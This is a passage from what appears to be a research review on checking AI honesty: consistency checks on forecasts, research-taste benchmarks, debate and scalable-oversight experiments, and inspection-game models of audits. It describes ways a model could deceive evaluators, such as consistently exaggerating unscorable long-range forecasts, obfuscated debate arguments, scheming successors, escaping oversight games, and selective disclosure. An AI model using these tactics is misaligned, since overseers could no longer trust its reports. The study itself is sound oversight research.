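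Paleka and colleagues applied ten consistency checks to a range of models and compared the results with the models' Brier scores on resolved questions. With all the checks combined, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The correlation reached 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities, but was negative for the negation check on one set of questions. Better models may be both more consistent and more accurate, so these correlations don't show that making a model consistent would make it accurate. Adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions did not reliably improve its accuracy or its performance on other checks. Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which will show whether the correlation holds over longer periods.

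Yuan and colleagues had more success. They trained a small model to read a GPT-5.1 forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the probabilities together. On ForecastBench questions, this reduced measures of inconsistency by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. But the training also used the outcomes of resolved questions, so the experiment doesn't show that consistency alone would have been enough. A language model without this training removed every contradiction they measured, but its Brier score was 4% worse than the original forecaster's.

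The main weakness of these checks as tests of honesty is that false forecasts can be perfectly consistent. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of them. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely but reports 90% passes the negation check by giving the opposite event 10%. Fluri and colleagues hoped that consistency checks might help detect lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That advantage may shrink as models get better at telling consistent lies, and training them to pass the checks would give them practice at this.

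A model can still exaggerate a distant forecast when it is linked to one that resolves soon. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance that a new technology will be widespread in ten years. It gives a trial next year a 50% chance of success, and would put the ten-year probability at 90% after a success and 50% after a failure. These estimates are consistent, because 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. To claim 90% instead, the model can report the trial's chances honestly and raise the other two figures to 98% and 82%, which average 90%. The trial's result won't expose the exaggeration, because it is in the two figures that nobody can score for ten years.

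## Can judgement and research taste be checked, with or without AI help?

Suppose a laboratory asks an AI model which of two projects to fund. The model recommends project A because evaluators have tended to reward similar recommendations, although project B would have turned out better. This fits the functional definition of deception, but no proof checker can expose it, and no later event will show whether the recommendation was right, as one does for a forecast.

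Researchers call the ability to make such choices well "research taste". *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure it in language models, defines it as the intuitions and judgement that guide a researcher's decisions when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. It separates strategic taste, choosing which problem to work on, from tactical taste, choosing how to approach it.

People disagree about what makes a project good. One researcher may value a small but certain result, and another a small chance of an important one. Outcomes take years, and a laboratory that funds one project over another never learns what the other would have produced. Even the funded project's outcome is weak evidence of whether the choice was good, because a good idea can fail through poor execution.

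Anyone can check a sudoku by counting digits, but there is no comparable check for a recommendation to fund a particular project. Evaluators therefore fall back on their own taste, which is the ability they are trying to assess in the model. Leike claims that readers can recognise good research ideas, but this may be true even of readers who also mistake many bad ideas for good ones.

### Which research is easiest to evaluate?

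In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith asks how far AI systems could take over alignment research and sorts research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a measured quantity improved | Making a model better at predicting text; reducing how often it cheats |
| Normal science | They test hypotheses by experiment or check the mathematics | Physics; biology; most experiments on AI models |
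| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Philosophy; predictions about the distant future; plans for controlling AI systems that don't exist yet |

The ordering depends on how the work can be evaluated, not on the skills it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics, so Carlsmith counts it as normal science. Research can also become easier to evaluate over time. For example, researchers could not test some ideas about deceptive AI systems until models became capable enough.

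Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a weaker one with conceptual research, where disagreements last much longer. He adds that philosophers often agree about which papers are good even when they disagree about the answers. That agreement may be enough for his goal of getting AI systems to do research as well as the best people do, but it helps less with honesty. If evaluators would give equal marks to a skilful argument for either side of a question, their marks don't reward a model for arguing the side it has better reason to believe.

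Taste matters in all three kinds of research. A computer can check whether a number went up, but someone has to decide whether it was worth raising, and a biologist has to choose which experiment to run next.

Carlsmith also points out that people rarely judge a piece of work by its content alone. For example, police might believe a murder suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because they doubt that he could invent it. The same alibi would be weaker evidence if he were far more intelligent. Similarly, a scientist reviewing a colleague's paper usually has reason to think that the colleague was trying to get the right answer. An evaluator may not have reason to think the same of a model, so a review process that works for human research can fail for AI research of the same apparent quality.

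### Fuzzy tasks and shared errors

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make a similar distinction between individual tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks lack them, and reasonable experts may disagree about the results. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to specify exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognise buses reliably. The problem is with what Bowkis and colleagues call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

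Systematic flaws are worse than random ones because extra reviewers don't correct them. Suppose each reviewer catches 30% of a certain kind of false claim. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, together they will catch 66% of the claims. If all three have the same blind spot, they will catch only 30%. In the earlier example, honesty became the better strategy once evaluators caught 40% of false claims. Three independent reviewers would pass that threshold, but reviewers with the same blind spot would stay at 30% no matter how many were added.

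Whole fields can miss the same error. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Science has generally recovered from such errors because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers can't rely on later work to correct them when assessing whether a powerful AI system is safe to deploy, because a mistake could be catastrophic before anyone discovers it.

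Such an assessment has to combine many pieces of evidence, which is itself a hard-to-supervise task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes ten papers, each with some evidence that its successor is not "scheming", or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose an assessor starts with a 50% estimate that the successor is scheming, and each result is twice as likely if it isn't. Ten independent results would reduce the estimate to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten papers rely on one assumption about how models work. It has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the results are worthless as evidence. The probability of scheming is then roughly

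0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

which is about 50 times higher, even if every paper reports its results correctly.

AI systems that share weights and training data are likely to produce papers with correlated errors. Human reviewers also share biases, and researchers in a field tend to share methods and assumptions. Some links between papers are easy to see, such as a shared technique, but others appear only in larger groups of papers and not in any single pair.

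Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, a system might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Because AI systems produce research quickly, reviewers may also have less time for each piece.

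### Predicting which idea will work

Researchers have tried to measure taste by asking narrower questions with answers that can be checked. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from published AI papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked which had won on more benchmarks. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, which made a fair comparison more likely.

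OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, about the same as guessing, even with a tool that searched earlier papers. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs of ideas, it was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea too recent for the model to have read about. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right idea in both orders. On unpublished ideas from another study, some of them generated by AI, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

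The system was about as accurate when the older idea had won, so it doesn't seem to have relied on always choosing the newer one. That shortcut might have worked on this test because scientists usually report that their new method beats older ones. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead the system either.

Wen and colleagues then gave 45 harder pairs to 25 researchers who specialised in language models, with five people judging each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs and the fine-tuned system on 29, though with so few pairs, luck could account for much of the difference. The majority did about as well as a coin toss, even though individual experts agreed with it 75.1% of the time. If five people each tossed a coin, they would agree with their own majority 69% of the time on average. Agreement between evaluators is therefore weak evidence that they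 can tell good ideas from bad ones.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards. They fine-tuned a small model with 8 billion parameters, which chose the better idea in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. The true winner is less certain in these pairs because they can combine methods from different papers, and a difference in data or settings can decide which method wins. Wen and colleagues avoided such pairs for this reason. The training and test ideas also came from the same years, so the main test did not involve predicting later research, although Mule and colleagues report that the skill carried over to newer leaderboards from other fields.

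They also wanted the model to explain its choices. When they trained it by trial and error alone, it exploited the reward and gave incomplete reasoning. When they trained it on worked examples first, it gave coherent explanations and reached an accuracy of 71.35%. The benchmark result can confirm only which idea won, not whether the model's reasons were sound.

Both studies make taste checkable by fixing the benchmark in advance, so they don't check whether the benchmark measures anything important. A method can score best on every benchmark for a problem that hardly matters. Someone had also already judged both ideas in each pair worth developing and publishing, which itself takes taste. A system that is right 77% of the time could still be useless for deciding which problem to work on.

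### Comparing AI taste with human taste

No benchmark result shows whether a problem is worth solving, so other studies use people's judgements or choices as the standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed disagreements and could revise their scores, and the benchmark includes only judgements they held with strong confidence. Even after this filtering, *TASTE* estimated human agreement at only 77% on the 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, which, with so few pairs, is barely distinguishable from guessing.

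One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and argued that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. More time might improve agreement, but higher agreement would not show that the preferred proposals were better. The experts who predicted benchmark results agreed with one another fairly often but were right only half the time.

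We can use these accuracy rates to estimate how well such judges would support honesty. Suppose developers use a judge to check a model's claims that one idea is better than another, and the judge is equally likely to be wrong about true and false claims. At 77% accuracy, it would reject 77% of false claims and 23% of true ones. With the scores used earlier, a penalty on rejected claims just large enough to make honesty the higher-scoring choice would lower the score for a true claim by 0.24 points on average. At 60% accuracy, the score would fall by 0.53 points, two-thirds of what the model gains from a true claim over admitting that it doesn't know.

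Evaluators could use citations instead of opinions to measure research taste. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict how quickly papers would gain citations, and leading models did badly. But it also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of taste. For instance, papers may gain citations because their topic is fashionable.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower question, whether a research plan is sound. It reconstructs 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and uses the reviewers' soundness scores as the standard. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites *SoundnessBench* as evidence that AI judges rate unsound ideas as sound.

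Zhong and colleagues gave six language models access to the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The team compared these with what researchers went on to do, using 11,566 papers from the first eight months of 2026.

They summarised each paper and proposal under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another language model then judged whether a proposal matched a human paper under each heading. Rare matches counted for more, with a weight of

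−log₂ p,

where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper under that heading. A heading on which half the papers match has a weight of 1, and one on which a sixteenth match has a weight of 4. The final score is the weighted share of headings in the human papers that at least one AI proposal matched.

When Zhong and colleagues compared human papers with one another, the papers scored only 11–14%, because researchers in the same area usually pursue different ideas. The AI proposals reached 18% of this human level on average, and 26% on a similar measure of which earlier papers they cited. Letting the models write up to 17 times as many proposals did not come close to closing the gap. The models matched human papers far more often on the problem than on the approach, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that AI taste is limited more by deciding how to pursue a direction than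 by finding one.

However, Zhong and colleagues stress that the score measures how well models predict a research community's choices, not whether those choices are good. In their results, Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but human reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings.

Those ratings came from eleven reviewers, who scored 96 AI proposals and 96 of the human papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation and 20 points lower for expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper scored especially low on expected success, so Zhong and colleagues think these were mostly weaker ideas rather than good ones that people had overlooked. Proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower for feasibility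 and expected success.

The gap in expected success is hard to interpret. Reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so prejudice may have lowered the proposals' scores. Researchers also seldom publish ideas that failed, whereas nobody had tried the AI proposals. Expected success is only the reviewers' guess, and experts got guesses of this kind right about half the time when Wen and colleagues tested them. Zhong and colleagues also didn't test the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

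Researchers can test a proposal by having AI systems carry out the work and asking specialists to judge the result. Kirgis and colleagues did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

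The specialists did not accept the work just because the engineering was complete, so their judgement was a useful check. But unlike ordinary reviewers, they had studied the same questions themselves. Two cases also can't show how often reviewers would accept bad work, especially from a model that knew more about the question than they did.

### Debate and decomposition

Supporters of the objection can reply that evaluators don't have to judge alone. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker evaluator judge a stronger system, often with help from other AI systems. One method is decomposition, in which people or AI systems break a claim into smaller claims that are easier to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes another method, debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which is right.

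Debate can use decomposition to save the judge work. Suppose one AI system claims that a 500-page report supports a project. It breaks the claim into ten parts, and its opponent picks the part it thinks is false. The first system then breaks that part into ten, and the opponent picks again. After three rounds, they have narrowed 1,000 possible points of dispute to one. If that point is whether a table shows costs rising or falling, the judge only has to look at the table.

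If the original claim is false but follows from its parts, at least one part must be false. An honest opponent that can find a false part in every round will therefore win. Irving and colleagues showed that, in theory, a judge with polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory. It contains every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that it contains many more. Without the debate, a judge who received a certificate from a single system could confirm only the "yes" answers to problems in NP.

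Perfect play in a debate may require unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest system can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. The honest system must still be able to work through a complete argument for its answer, step by step.

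Sometimes an honest debater knows that a claim is false but can't find the flaw in the argument for it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated-arguments problem. For example, a quick mathematical test can show that a 1,000-digit product of two large primes isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. It can do this without knowing where the factor is. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't tell which one without factoring the number, which is practically impossible. If it picks a range at random, it will be wrong nine times out of ten, and the judge will then think that its objection has failed.

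A judge who could run the quick test wouldn't need this debate. But a long research argument could contain a flaw hidden in the same way, and there might be no quick test to find it.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial solution. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover must then choose an estimate to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example, an honest estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. To show that one of these estimates is wrong, the prover would need information about where the factor is. The honest system therefore no longer loses just because it can't find the flaw.

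The guarantee covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the estimates are slightly wrong. Suppose a true claim depends on 1,000 steps, and the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance of being correct. If the steps were independent, the chance that all of them were correct would be about 37%. The judge would then reject a true claim even though each estimate was almost right. An honest prover would have to find a stable argument for the claim, and there may not be one.

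Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, who co-proposed debate, point out that when a research judgement is broken into smaller claims, some of those claims will also be fuzzy. For example, a debate about whether a model is scheming might depend on how relevant an experiment on a different model is. The judge can't settle that by looking at a table, and experts may disagree about it. Decomposition still helps if the smaller judgements are easier than the original one, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

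Bowkis and colleagues also argue that existing methods lack a satisfactory way to combine the answers. Standard debate treats the parts of a claim as steps in a deductive argument, so the claim follows if every part is true. In a safety assessment, each part is true only with some probability, and many of the parts may be wrong for the same reason. A judge could therefore be right about all ten papers on scheming and still be badly overconfident in the overall conclusion.

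### Does AI help keep pace with the gap?

In experiments, debate has helped most when the judge lacks information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported that debate made judges more accurate on questions about passages they couldn't read. Accuracy rose from 60% to 88% for people and from 48% to 76% for AI judges. The debaters could quote from the passages, which gave the judges facts they otherwise lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found mixed results on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, which is closer to the situation in the erosion forecast.

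AI critics, which point out flaws for a person to confirm, have a similar limitation. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reported that critics found more bugs in code than paid human reviewers, but that they also described some bugs that didn't exist. A programmer can run the code to see whether a bug is real, but nobody can quickly confirm a critic's complaint that a research question is unimportant.

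Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight depends on the size of the capability gap. They had language models play four games, each between a "Guard" that carries out the oversight and a "Houdini" that tries to defeat it. They measured ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. If E_G is the Guard's rating at a game and E_H is the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

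1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A Guard whose rating is 400 points lower therefore wins 1 game in 11. A model's rating at a particular game can differ from its general rating, which the researchers took from a public ranking of chatbots. They fitted lines relating the rating at each game to the general rating, and used them to estimate the chance of successful oversight when the strongest system has a general rating 400 points above the first overseer's.

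| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after reading a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These percentages are calculations from a model, not the share of games the Guards actually won. They allow for oversight in several stages, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Oversight succeeds only if every stage does, and the researchers used the number of stages that made this most likely.

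Debate's estimated success rate is 51.7%, and a judge who tossed a coin after a single debate would be right 50% of the time. Debate still looks much safer than the other three games, where a player acting at random almost never wins. As the gap widens, the estimates generally get worse, and Debate's levels off at about 50%.

The debates gave some reason for optimism. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating them. If this held for much stronger systems, a wider gap between debater and judge would do little harm by itself, and developers could improve oversight by improving the judge. But the pattern did not appear on every question set. On one, more capable judges did hardly any better.

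In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the Houdinis more than the Guards. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better from the Guard.

The games are also much simpler than research, and each has a definite winner. The researchers told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and used models well behind today's best. The results suggest that AI help might keep pace with the gap when a debate can reduce a claim to something the judge can verify. They offer no direct evidence that it would for research taste, where a debate may end in a dispute over which of two experiments matters more. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues wrote that there had been minimal progress on reliable ways to train AI systems for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.

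Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because he thinks evaluators only need to recognise research as good as the best human work, not research far beyond it. He also suggests experiments to measure how much AI help improves judgement. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach the same results with the model's help. Or they could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps readers find them.

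Bowkis and colleagues likewise propose tests on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. These tests would show how close AI help can bring a non-expert to an expert's level. But they require someone who already knows the right answer, so they can't directly test claims that no expert can judge.

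## Can claims be cheap to check and still mislead?

Evaluators have no reliable way to check research taste, however much effort they put in. Many other claims are easy to check reliably, but a check keeps a sender honest only if somebody runs it. An evaluator who found nothing wrong in the last hundred reports has good reason not to check the next one, and once evaluators stop checking, senders can gain by sending false reports.

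### The inspection game

Game theorists took up this problem during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to check whether the other was complying with arms agreements. In the inspection game, one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to inspect, and neither sees the other's choice first. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the standard solution, which also applies to an evaluator who checks claims.

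Let c be the cost of a check, d the detection rate, as before, and B the amount the evaluator saves for each false claim exposed. If a share p of claims is false, a check saves p·d·B on average. Checking is worthwhile when this exceeds c, so the evaluator is indifferent at

p = c/(d·B).

With B = 100 and d = 0.95, a check that costs 1 gives a share of about 1%, and one that costs 20 gives about 21%.

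The players can't settle into always doing the same thing. If the evaluator always checks, the sender does better by being honest and stops making false claims. The checks then find nothing, so the evaluator stops checking, and the sender gains from false claims again. In the only equilibrium, both players randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. The evaluator therefore checks just often enough that lying and honesty give the sender the same expected score, which means the honesty condition derived earlier holds with equality. With the scores used there (G = 1, H = 0.2 and L = 1) and d = 0.95, the evaluator checks about 42% of claims.

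Cheaper checks thus reduce false claims, but only until checking is no longer worthwhile. Heavier penalties may not reduce false claims at all. If the penalty L rises from 1 to 3, the evaluator needs to check only 21% of claims to deter the sender, but the share of false claims stays the same. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit this observation to George Tsebelis, who applied the game to crime. In their version, the inspector collects the fine, so a larger fine makes inspection more profitable and does reduce violations. An evaluator collects nothing when a model loses points in training, so Tsebelis's conclusion fits training better.

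When a check costs 20, checking is worthwhile only if the share of false claims is above the break-even share of 21%. If a capable model fails 10% of its tasks and claims success every time, only 10% of its claims are false. An evaluator who used this threshold would never check them, and the model would gain nothing by admitting a failure.

### Committing to check

This equilibrium arises because the evaluator decides each time whether a check is worthwhile. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows what changes if an inspector commits to a schedule in advance. In a small example, the inspector can make one visit in two days, and a violator gains 1 by succeeding and loses 1 if caught. The inspector visits on the first day with probability 1/3. Violating on the first day is then worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. Waiting is worth the same, because with probability 1/3 the inspector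 has already used the visit, leaving the second day free.

If the inspector doesn't publicly commit to its inspection probabilities, the other player also randomises and breaks the rules on the first day a third of the time. If the inspector does commit to the same probabilities, the other player obeys as long as a visit remains. Nothing deters a violation after the last visit, so an audit budget stops deterring violations once it has visibly run out.

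Developers can make this kind of commitment in training by writing the audit rate into the training software, which then runs the checks regardless of whether each one seems worthwhile. At a checking cost of 20, a fixed rate just above 42% would cost the evaluator about 8.4 per claim and make honesty the better policy. Without the commitment, falsehoods and checks together would cost about 21 per claim. But under the commitment the checks find almost nothing, so the audit budget is an obvious target for cuts.

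Users seldom commit in advance to checking a model's claims. Someone who asks a chatbot for a citation decides on the spot whether to look it up. If developers train a model on users' ratings, the audit rate depends on how often those users check.

Developers may also be able to choose whether a check is more prone to missing lies or to raising false alarms. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) adds an imperfect lie detector to a signalling game and proves that detectors tuned to catch more lies lead to more honest behaviour than detectors tuned to avoid false alarms. But its numerical results suggest that the receiver does best when the two error rates are equal, so the detector that makes senders most honest may not be the one that serves receivers best.

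### More output than people can review

Checking a claim takes time the checker could spend on something else, and that time becomes more valuable when there is more to check. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the cost of verification to become the main limit on what an economy gains from AI. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and can't fall as fast. More and more tasks therefore become cheap for AI to do but too expensive for people to verify. They point out that the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds.

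Catalini and colleagues also argue that companies will find it profitable to use unverified work, because they keep the savings while other people bear some of the harm. In the inspection game, if a company bears only half the loss from a false claim, B falls from 100 to 50. At a checking cost of 20, this doubles the break-even share of false claims to 42%. The researchers also expect a shortage of skilled checkers, since junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that AI now takes over.

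Their argument is theoretical, and it assumes that verification needs human time, which computer-checked proofs largely avoid.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of what happens to code review when output grows. It followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes merged per engineer. The company reached the goal ten months later. By then, the total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes on average.

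| Kind of review | Share of changes at first | Share by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some of these silent approvals may have followed a careful reading. Still, the fall in the share of reviews with comments is what we would expect from the inspection game when time for checking is scarcer.

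The game also predicts more bad work, but He and colleagues found no clear sign of that. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to add a feature. But these measures miss problems that nobody has noticed, and a rising number of changes lowers the share that undo earlier work. If quality did hold up, the reviews that people dropped may have been catching little, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same problems. The study covers a single company, chosen partly for its enthusiasm about AI. It measures the quality of code, not whether a model described its work honestly.

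### How cheaper checks can backfire

In the inspection game, cheaper checks never lead to more false claims, because the sender can only choose between a true claim and a false one. A sender that also decides how much information to publish can respond to cheaper checks by publishing less.

*Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) models a sender, such as a firm selling a product, that wants receivers to accept something that may be good or bad. Before the firm knows whether the product is good, it commits to a public test and to reporting the result honestly. A more informative test costs more. Each receiver sees the result, may pay to learn the truth for certain, and then accepts or rejects the product.

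In a case worked out from their formulas, 10% of products are good, a wrong decision costs a receiver 1, and receivers accept a product if it has at least a 50% chance of being good. Their costs of checking are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The firm's best test fails 80% of products, all of them bad, and passes the other 20%, half of which are good. After a pass, a check is worth 0.5 to a receiver, so half of them check and the rest accept without checking. Overall, receivers accept 15% of the time. The test costs the firm the equivalent of 10 percentage points of acceptance, so it nets 5, compared with 1 if it ran no test.

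If the cost of checking is halved, so that it ranges from 0 to 0.5, everyone who sees a pass checks. Acceptance falls to 10%, which only just covers the cost of the test. The firm does better by publishing nothing and relying on the few receivers who check anyway and find a good product, which gives it 2% acceptance without paying for a test. Without a test result, most receivers don't think a check is worth the cost, so they reject the product.

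| Outcome for receivers | Checks cost up to 1 | Checks cost up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who pay for a check | 10% | 20% |
| Share who end up certain of the truth | 90% | 20% |
| Share who decide wrongly | 5% | 8% |
| Average spending on checks | 0.025 | 0.01 |

Receivers check twice as often but know far less. The money they save on checks doesn't make up for the extra mistakes, and the firm is worse off too.

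Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that this happens under the following conditions. Let π be the share of good products, κ the price of public information, and 1/r the highest cost of checking, so that a larger r means cheaper checks. Before the change, the values must satisfy

2 < κ < 4(1 − π) and 4π < r < 4 − κ.

In the example, π = 0.1, κ = 2.5, and r rises from 1 to 2. Receivers at every threshold then end up worse informed on average, even though their costs of checking differ. This result requires r to end at 2 or slightly less, and receivers to have nearly the same threshold for accepting, close to 50%.

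Outside these conditions the result can disappear or reverse, so it shows that cheaper checking can backfire but not that it usually does. If all receivers have the 50% threshold and κ is below 2, cheaper checks never make the firm's test less informative and sometimes make it more so. If receivers' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, checking has no effect on total acceptance. Lukyanov and Safaryan also cite an earlier model by Matysková and Montes in which the sender provides information for free, and cheaper checking never hurts a receiver who faces a yes-or-no choice like this one.

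The sender in this model never lies, so the harm comes entirely from what it stops publishing. A company that pays for public tests of its AI system might likewise drop them if its customers could run their own. Developers who train an AI system have more control, because they can require it to supply the same evidence no matter how easy checking becomes.

Sharing the results of checks has a different effect. Suppose each of ten receivers would have a 50% chance of checking if they had to rely on their own checks. If every finding reaches everyone, each receiver checks only about 14% of the time, since someone else may do it. But each has a 77% chance of learning the truth, provided the sender publishes as much as before.

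### True statements that leave things out

A sender can also withhold information by choosing which true statements to make. A model might report that its code passed 40 tests and omit that it failed 10 others. The statement would pass any check of its truth, but a reader could easily conclude that the code works.

The classic reply is that evaluators can infer bad news from a sender's silence. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) traces this argument to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. Imagine sellers whose products have a quality from 1 to 10, which they can prove but can't misstate. A seller with a 10 will prove it, because buyers will then buy more. Buyers can then infer that any silent seller has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 gains by proving that too. The same reasoning applies down the scale until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by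 speaking. Economists call this "unravelling". If it worked perfectly, evaluators could treat every omission as bad news, and selective disclosure wouldn't mislead them.

Titova and Zhang show that unravelling can fail when the receiver has only a few possible actions. Suppose that quality levels from 1 to 10 are equally common, and that a buyer either buys one product or doesn't, and buys if its expected quality is at least 6.5. Every seller with a quality of 3 or more can truthfully say "at least 3". Their average quality is 6.5, so the buyer buys. Sellers with a quality of 7 or more have no reason to be more precise, because they make the sale anyway. The buyer therefore buys some products of quality 3 to 6 that a fully informed buyer would have refused, although no seller has said anything false. Evaluators who only pass or fail a piece of work may have the same problem, since a model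 with excellent work gains nothing by distinguishing it from work that barely passes.

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) cites Dye (1985) for the point that omissions become ambiguous when evidence is costly or sometimes unavailable. If a model leaves the last ten tests out of its report and may not have had time to run them, a reader can't tell whether it is hiding ten failures.

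Developers can remove some of this ambiguity by specifying in advance what a report must contain. If every report must give the results of all 50 tests, and the evaluator counts a missing result as a failure, the model can't gain by leaving one out. This requires the evaluator to know what the model could have disclosed, which is easy with a fixed set of tests but much harder in an open-ended investigation where the model chooses what to look at.

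### Penalising falsehood or penalising deception

Selective disclosure misleads without any false statement, but a literally false statement can also leave the right impression. Suppose a test suite scores a model's code at 7 out of 10, but the model has detected that a faulty test wrongly took off 2 points. Reporting "7" would be literally true, but "9" would give a better idea of the code's quality.

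Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, analyse what happens when penalties target one or the other. In a simplified version of their model, the sender knows a fact s but has to describe it in an imperfect language, in which the literally true report is s + x. In the example, s is 9 and x is −2. The sender chooses a report r, and the receiver, who knows the sender's incentives but not x, forms an estimate P. The sender's payoff is

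P − (k/2)(r − s − x)² − (m/2)(P − s)²,

where k sets the penalty for literal falsehood and m the penalty for deception. The first term means that the sender always wants a higher estimate. The table gives results calculated from their formulas for a case in which s and x vary equally.

| Penalty for falsehood (k) | Penalty for deception (m) | Average exaggeration, in standard deviations of s | Receiver's remaining uncertainty |
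|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.1 | 1% |
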